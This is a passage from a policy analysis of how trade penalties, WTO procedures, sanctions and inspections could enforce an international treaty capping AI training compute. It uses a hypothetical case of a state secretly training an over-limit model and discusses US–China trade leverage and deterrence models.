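| Trade measures | Import ban; optional chip export ban | Chip and equipment ban on non-members; possible sanctions on violators | None in the recommended provisions |
| Who triggers them | The certification body | The US–China council, or a single member before using force | Nobody |

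### What the study of treaty effects found

Trager and colleagues and Scholefield and colleagues both cite Hoffman and colleagues (2022), *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, to support the use of trade measures. That study reviewed 224 earlier studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones in a statistical analysis. It found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except for those governing trade and finance. Among the features that drafters control, only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to improve the results of treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security.

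The AI proposals combine these two findings. Trager and colleagues cite the study as evidence that agreements work best when they have enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance laws. Scholefield and colleagues describe treaties as more effective when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. But the study's first finding is about a treaty's subject, and its second is about enforcement of any kind. Neither compares treaties that have trade penalties with those that have other penalties.

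The success of trade treaties is weak evidence that trade penalties would help an AI treaty. A tariff agreement benefits exporters on both sides, who will lobby their governments to keep it, and if one side cheats, the other can raise its own tariffs. AI companies have no similar reason to defend a limit on training. Threatening Norvia's furniture makers with a tariff might make them want Norvia to comply, but that claim needs its own evidence.

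The finding on enforcement is more relevant, though it doesn't prove that enforcement caused the better results. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. Suppose they put penalties into 20 easy treaties, of which 16 succeed, and leave them out of 80 difficult ones, of which 16 also succeed. The success rate would be 80 per cent with penalties and 20 per cent without, even if the penalties had no effect. Researchers can allow for some differences between treaties, but they can't easily measure how much a government already wanted to comply.

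Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties seemed to work through socialisation and shared norms more than through longer-term legal processes. This is consistent with Abman and colleagues' finding that the enforceability of ozone clauses in trade agreements made no difference. Their study is closer to the AI proposals.

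## How each route would work against a breach of an AI training limit

Suppose Estria, Norvia and 28 other states have signed a treaty that bans training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Norvia's government secretly trains one with five times that amount, using 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in an undeclared data centre. A month after the run ends, a Norvian engineer tells Estria about it. Estria wants to raise its duty on Norvian furniture from 5 to 30 per cent until Norvia deletes the model and opens the site to inspectors.

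Norvia's run isn't enormous. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used about the same amount of computation to train gpt-oss-120B, which it released in 2025. On their assumptions about the chips, Norvia's run would take about six days.

Norvia will probably deny the breach, and proof is hard to get. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method for known data centres, in which inspectors check a register of what the chips did and assess whether the unexplained time is enough for a violation. But 10,000 chips supply 3.65 million chip-days a year, and a run at the limit takes only about 11,700. If the records accounted for 98 per cent of the chips' time, the other 2 per cent would be enough for six such runs. To rule out even one run, inspectors would need records covering about 99.7 per cent. An undeclared site has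 no register, so Estria would depend on witnesses, intelligence and records of where chips were sold.

### Five ways to justify the duty

Governments would have to create a shared package before the breach, either by negotiating the training limit as a WTO agreement or by signing a new bundle of trade and AI commitments with one system for disputes. In the WTO version, a panel would decide whether Norvia had broken the limit, and permission to retaliate would then be automatic. Norvia could still block the case by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members, unless both states had joined the interim arbitration arrangement. Norvia's best defence would be to admit the breach and argue that the permitted retaliation is zero, because WTO arbitrators measure retaliation by the trade a complainant has lost, and a secret training run would not reduce Estria's exports. The package would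 therefore need its own scale of penalties, perhaps a fixed sum for each 10²⁴ FLOP over the limit.

If the furniture agreement has a suspension clause that names the training limit as an essential element, Estria can decide for itself whether to suspend, and only its own politicians can block the decision. Norvia would argue that one run, at a scale companies had reached before the treaty existed, isn't serious enough to justify suspension. Drafters could get around this argument and Norvia's denials by also making refusal of an inspection a ground for suspension, because a refusal is much easier to prove. Scher and colleagues' draft requires a state to let inspectors in within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection, but the executive council has to agree on that call by consensus, and the inspected state has a say in choosing the inspectors. Even a well-drafted clause would safely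 cover only the loss of Norvia's special rate, not the 30 per cent duty.

Estria could invoke GATT's security exception without a new agreement or anyone's permission. It could raise the duty the same day, and a panel would review it only if Norvia complained. Norvia's best defence is that there is no emergency. As with the hidden data centre considered earlier, Norvia would probably win unless it meant to use the model as a weapon or relations had collapsed. The treaty's wording might help Estria a little, because in Scher and colleagues' draft members recognise that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten all of them. Norvia would reply that a model of this size is not superintelligence.

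If Estria called the duty a countermeasure, it would need a real breach and prior notice, but not a treaty clause authorizing the duty. It would probably count as an injured state, as a member of a disarmament treaty would. But Norvia has an unusually good reply, which is that it can't stop a training run that ended a month ago. Estria would have to argue that keeping the model continues the breach, or that reparation means deleting it. A treaty that banned possessing over-limit models as well as training them would settle the point. Estria would still struggle to know when to lift the duty, since Norvia could keep a copy of the model on a portable drive. As in the tuna dispute, suspending landing rights would be safer than raising the duty.

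A Security Council order would put Estria in the strongest legal position and would need no new agreement, but a permanent member friendly to Norvia could veto it.

### If Norvia is small, powerful or outside the treaty

If Norvia were small and sold most of its furniture to treaty members, any of these routes would hurt it, and its best protection would be a powerful ally. Norvia might also only host the data centre, while a foreign company rents the chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes a US rule aimed at such hosts, which the Department of Commerce released on 16 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies from China, Russia and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The department said its response to countries that tolerate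 evasion could include import restrictions.

That is probably the closest any government has come to threatening trade penalties over AI computation, although the rule enforces American policy, not a treaty. It is also too loose for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because 750 chips would reach that limit in about 16 days on Scher and colleagues' assumptions.

If Norvia could veto both a Security Council order and a finding by the treaty's own council, Estria could still use a suspension clause, the security exception or a countermeasure. But it would be acting alone against a state that could retaliate.

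If Norvia never joined the treaty, Estria could normally use only the trade exceptions and the Security Council. An outsider could also lead members to leave the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers when members might leave by citing a fundamental change of circumstances, the ground the European Community used to suspend its agreement with Yugoslavia. Finke thinks a likely case is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have. If Norvia gained such a chance, Estria might respond by leaving the treaty.

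### How fast a penalty could arrive

Past cases suggest how long each route would take.

| Route | Fastest plausible start | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shared package | More than a year, counting the panel and the time allowed for compliance | Antigua complained in 2003 and received permission to retaliate in 2013 |
| Suspension clause | At once if urgent; 30 days under the EU–UK agreement | The EU's proposal on Israel had no majority after 14 months |
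| Security exception | At once | Russia restricted transit in 2016, and a panel ruled on it in 2019 |
| Countermeasure | Perhaps a few weeks, for notice and talks | Four states cut off Qatar in 2017 and settled in 2021 without a ruling on whether this was lawful |
| Security Council | Days | Sanctions came five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, but 15 months after the IAEA found Iran in non-compliance |

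None of these routes would stop a six-day run that Estria didn't know about. A larger run would give Estria more time, because Norvia would need about four months to reach a hundred times the limit with the same 10,000 chips. Building a data centre also takes months. Finke cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site would take twelve.

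Estria could use a suspension clause or the security exception while Norvia was still building, but a WTO case would end long after the model was finished. This is a good reason to penalize undeclared chips and construction sites, which come before the training run and are easier to see. Scher and colleagues' draft sets its deadlines in hours and days, in the hope that members will wait for a ruling before using force.

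A slow penalty can still deter if the violator is sure it will come, but the delay weakens it. With the discount factor of 0.8 used in the earlier examples, a penalty that starts five years late counts for only a third as much as an immediate one.

### Automatic penalties and wrong findings

Governments could save time with an automatic penalty modeled on snapback. Once inspectors reported a breach, Norvia would lose its low tariffs after 30 days unless the members voted to preserve them. Norvia could no longer hope that Estria's ministers would be too afraid to impose the penalty, and its friends would have to defend it openly.

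Automatic penalties are dangerous because the inspectors may be wrong. Suppose one of the 30 members cheats in a typical year, and the inspectors catch a cheat nine times in ten but wrongly accuse 5 per cent of the members that comply. On average they would make 0.9 correct accusations a year and 1.45 false ones, so about six in ten automatic penalties would fall on innocent states.

A second inspection would make wrongful penalties much rarer. If another team with the same error rates had to confirm each accusation, and made its mistakes independently of the first team, only about 8 per cent of penalties would be wrong. In practice, the same forged document might mislead both teams, so the improvement would be smaller. A second inspection would still be worth a few weeks' delay in most cases.

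A wrongly punished state may also retaliate, or decide that complying is pointless. Estria could limit the damage by keeping the extra duty in a separate account and refunding it if a second inspection cleared Norvia. It couldn't do the same with a chip ban, because Norvia would never get back the months it had spent without chips.

### What the United States and China can do to each other

So far, Estria has been able to threaten Norvia without worrying much about retaliation. The United States and China, the two countries whose participation matters most to a training limit, would each have to worry about it, because each has restricted exports that the other needs.

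| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits exports of advanced chips to China | |
| December 2024 | Expands limits on chip technology and equipment | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| April 2025 | Announces "reciprocal" tariffs on most countries | Controls exports of seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Adopts the Affiliates Rule; threatens a 100 per cent tariff | Widens its rare-earth controls |
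| November 2025 | Suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year; drops the 100 per cent tariff | Suspends the October controls and the mineral ban for a year |
| November 2026 | Extends its suspension to 10 January 2027; tightens rules on chips in overseas data centres | Extends its suspensions to 10 January for rare earths and 27 January for the mineral ban |

The Affiliates Rule would extend American export restrictions to foreign companies that are at least half owned by businesses on certain restricted lists. China's leverage comes from its share of rare earth processing. It produced 91 per cent of the world's refined magnet rare earths in 2024, according to an International Energy Agency figure cited in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

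According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), a law firm's note, the United States agreed to suspend its Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on rare earths. Washington thus bargained with a rule it had presented as a security measure. Neither government was enforcing a treaty, but a chip ban imposed for breaking a training limit could be bargained away in the same way, since the violator would only have to withhold something the other side couldn't easily do without.

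The pressure had limits. Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025) reported that the October 2025 truce also covered tariffs, soybeans and Chinese investigations of American chip companies. But the truce left the basic American restrictions on chip exports in place. China kept its general licensing system and its ban on mineral exports for American military use, according to an analyst quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

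The United States did loosen its chip limits separately. It began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-line chip. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* cites congressional data showing that the US approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, 90 times as many as Norvia used. It's hard to say how much China's minerals had to do with this, because the US government also had a financial incentive, taking 25 per cent of the H200 sales.

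The truce resembles snapback in one respect. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the Affiliates Rule will return when the suspension ends unless the US government acts again. The US government has complained that China hasn't fully kept its promises on rare earths and farm purchases. If the two governments can't agree on whether China has issued enough export licences, they would find it harder to agree about a secret training run.

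In early December 2026 the truce was still in force. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to the German investor site article *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). The United States had proposed a 20 per cent tariff on a large share of Chinese exports, which could rise to 40 per cent if talks failed. Fakti.bg's *New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China* (2026) reported that the tariff might take effect in February or March 2027. At a summit in September, the two governments had agreed to extend the truce, cut some tariffs and start a dialogue on AI. They were therefore already negotiating trade and AI together, though this is still far from making trade rights depend on a training limit.

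### When the gain from cheating is too large

Even a sender that didn't fear retaliation might be unable to impose a large enough penalty. In the repeated-game model, with a discount factor of 0.8, a government that permanently loses an agreement loses four times the agreement's yearly value. If all Norvia's trade with treaty members is worth 100 a year to it, and the training treaty is worth 10, it would lose 440 if both ended.

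If Norvia gains 50 from a secret run, perhaps from extra sales by its AI companies, losing the treaty offsets 40 of that. The other members would need to suspend trade worth only 2.5 a year to offset the rest. If the gain is 500, Norvia would still be 60 better off even if the other members permanently ended all trade with it.

A military advantage would make cheating more tempting, because Norvia might use it to escape the punishment. If a successful run gave Norvia an even chance of forcing the others to restore trade at once, the expected loss would fall from 440 to 240, and a gain of 250 would make cheating worthwhile.

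### How much enforcement a training limit needs

Scher and colleagues accept that trade penalties may not be enough, so they would use sanctions first and keep force available. They want the threat to deter even a government that wrongly sees superintelligence as a prize. They expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in other potential developers or hold them back.

The threat is least convincing against those two countries, since bombing a data centre in either could start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues mention alternatives that they left out of their draft. Each country could install shutdown switches in the other's data centres, or new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. These measures would be much harder to agree on than a tariff, but they would reduce what a violator could gain rather than try to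 match it with a penalty.

Finke assumes that no such switches exist, so great powers would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke adds that reputation is worth more if states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain. On this view, Norvia would worry more about whether anyone would sign another agreement with it than about a furniture duty. Finke's assumption is deliberately pessimistic, and the paper is about how limits on AI should end, so it isn't evidence that reputation would be enough.

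Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic. They assume that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and argue that a race to build it would therefore risk war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home. If leaders understood this, each would prefer to hold back as long as the other side did. They write that fear of the conflict a race could cause "may be enforcement enough".

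Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a simple game. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state does best to hold back if it thinks the other is at least one-in-nine likely to do the same. Even very imperfect inspections could therefore provide enough reassurance. They also doubt that any realistic commitment could change a state's choice when its survival is at stake, which would rule out tariffs as a deterrent in a real race.

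The result depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If a government believed it could control the technology and dominate its rivals, it might value racing alone at 12 instead of 2. It would then race whatever it expected the other side to do. With a trade penalty of 3 for racing alone, it would hold back if it thought there was at least an even chance that the other side would too. If it valued racing alone at 100, the same penalty would make no difference.

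Trade penalties are therefore most useful against violations with a moderate payoff. Norvia's secret run could well be such a violation, since companies were already training models of that size in 2025 and none gave its owner a decisive military advantage.
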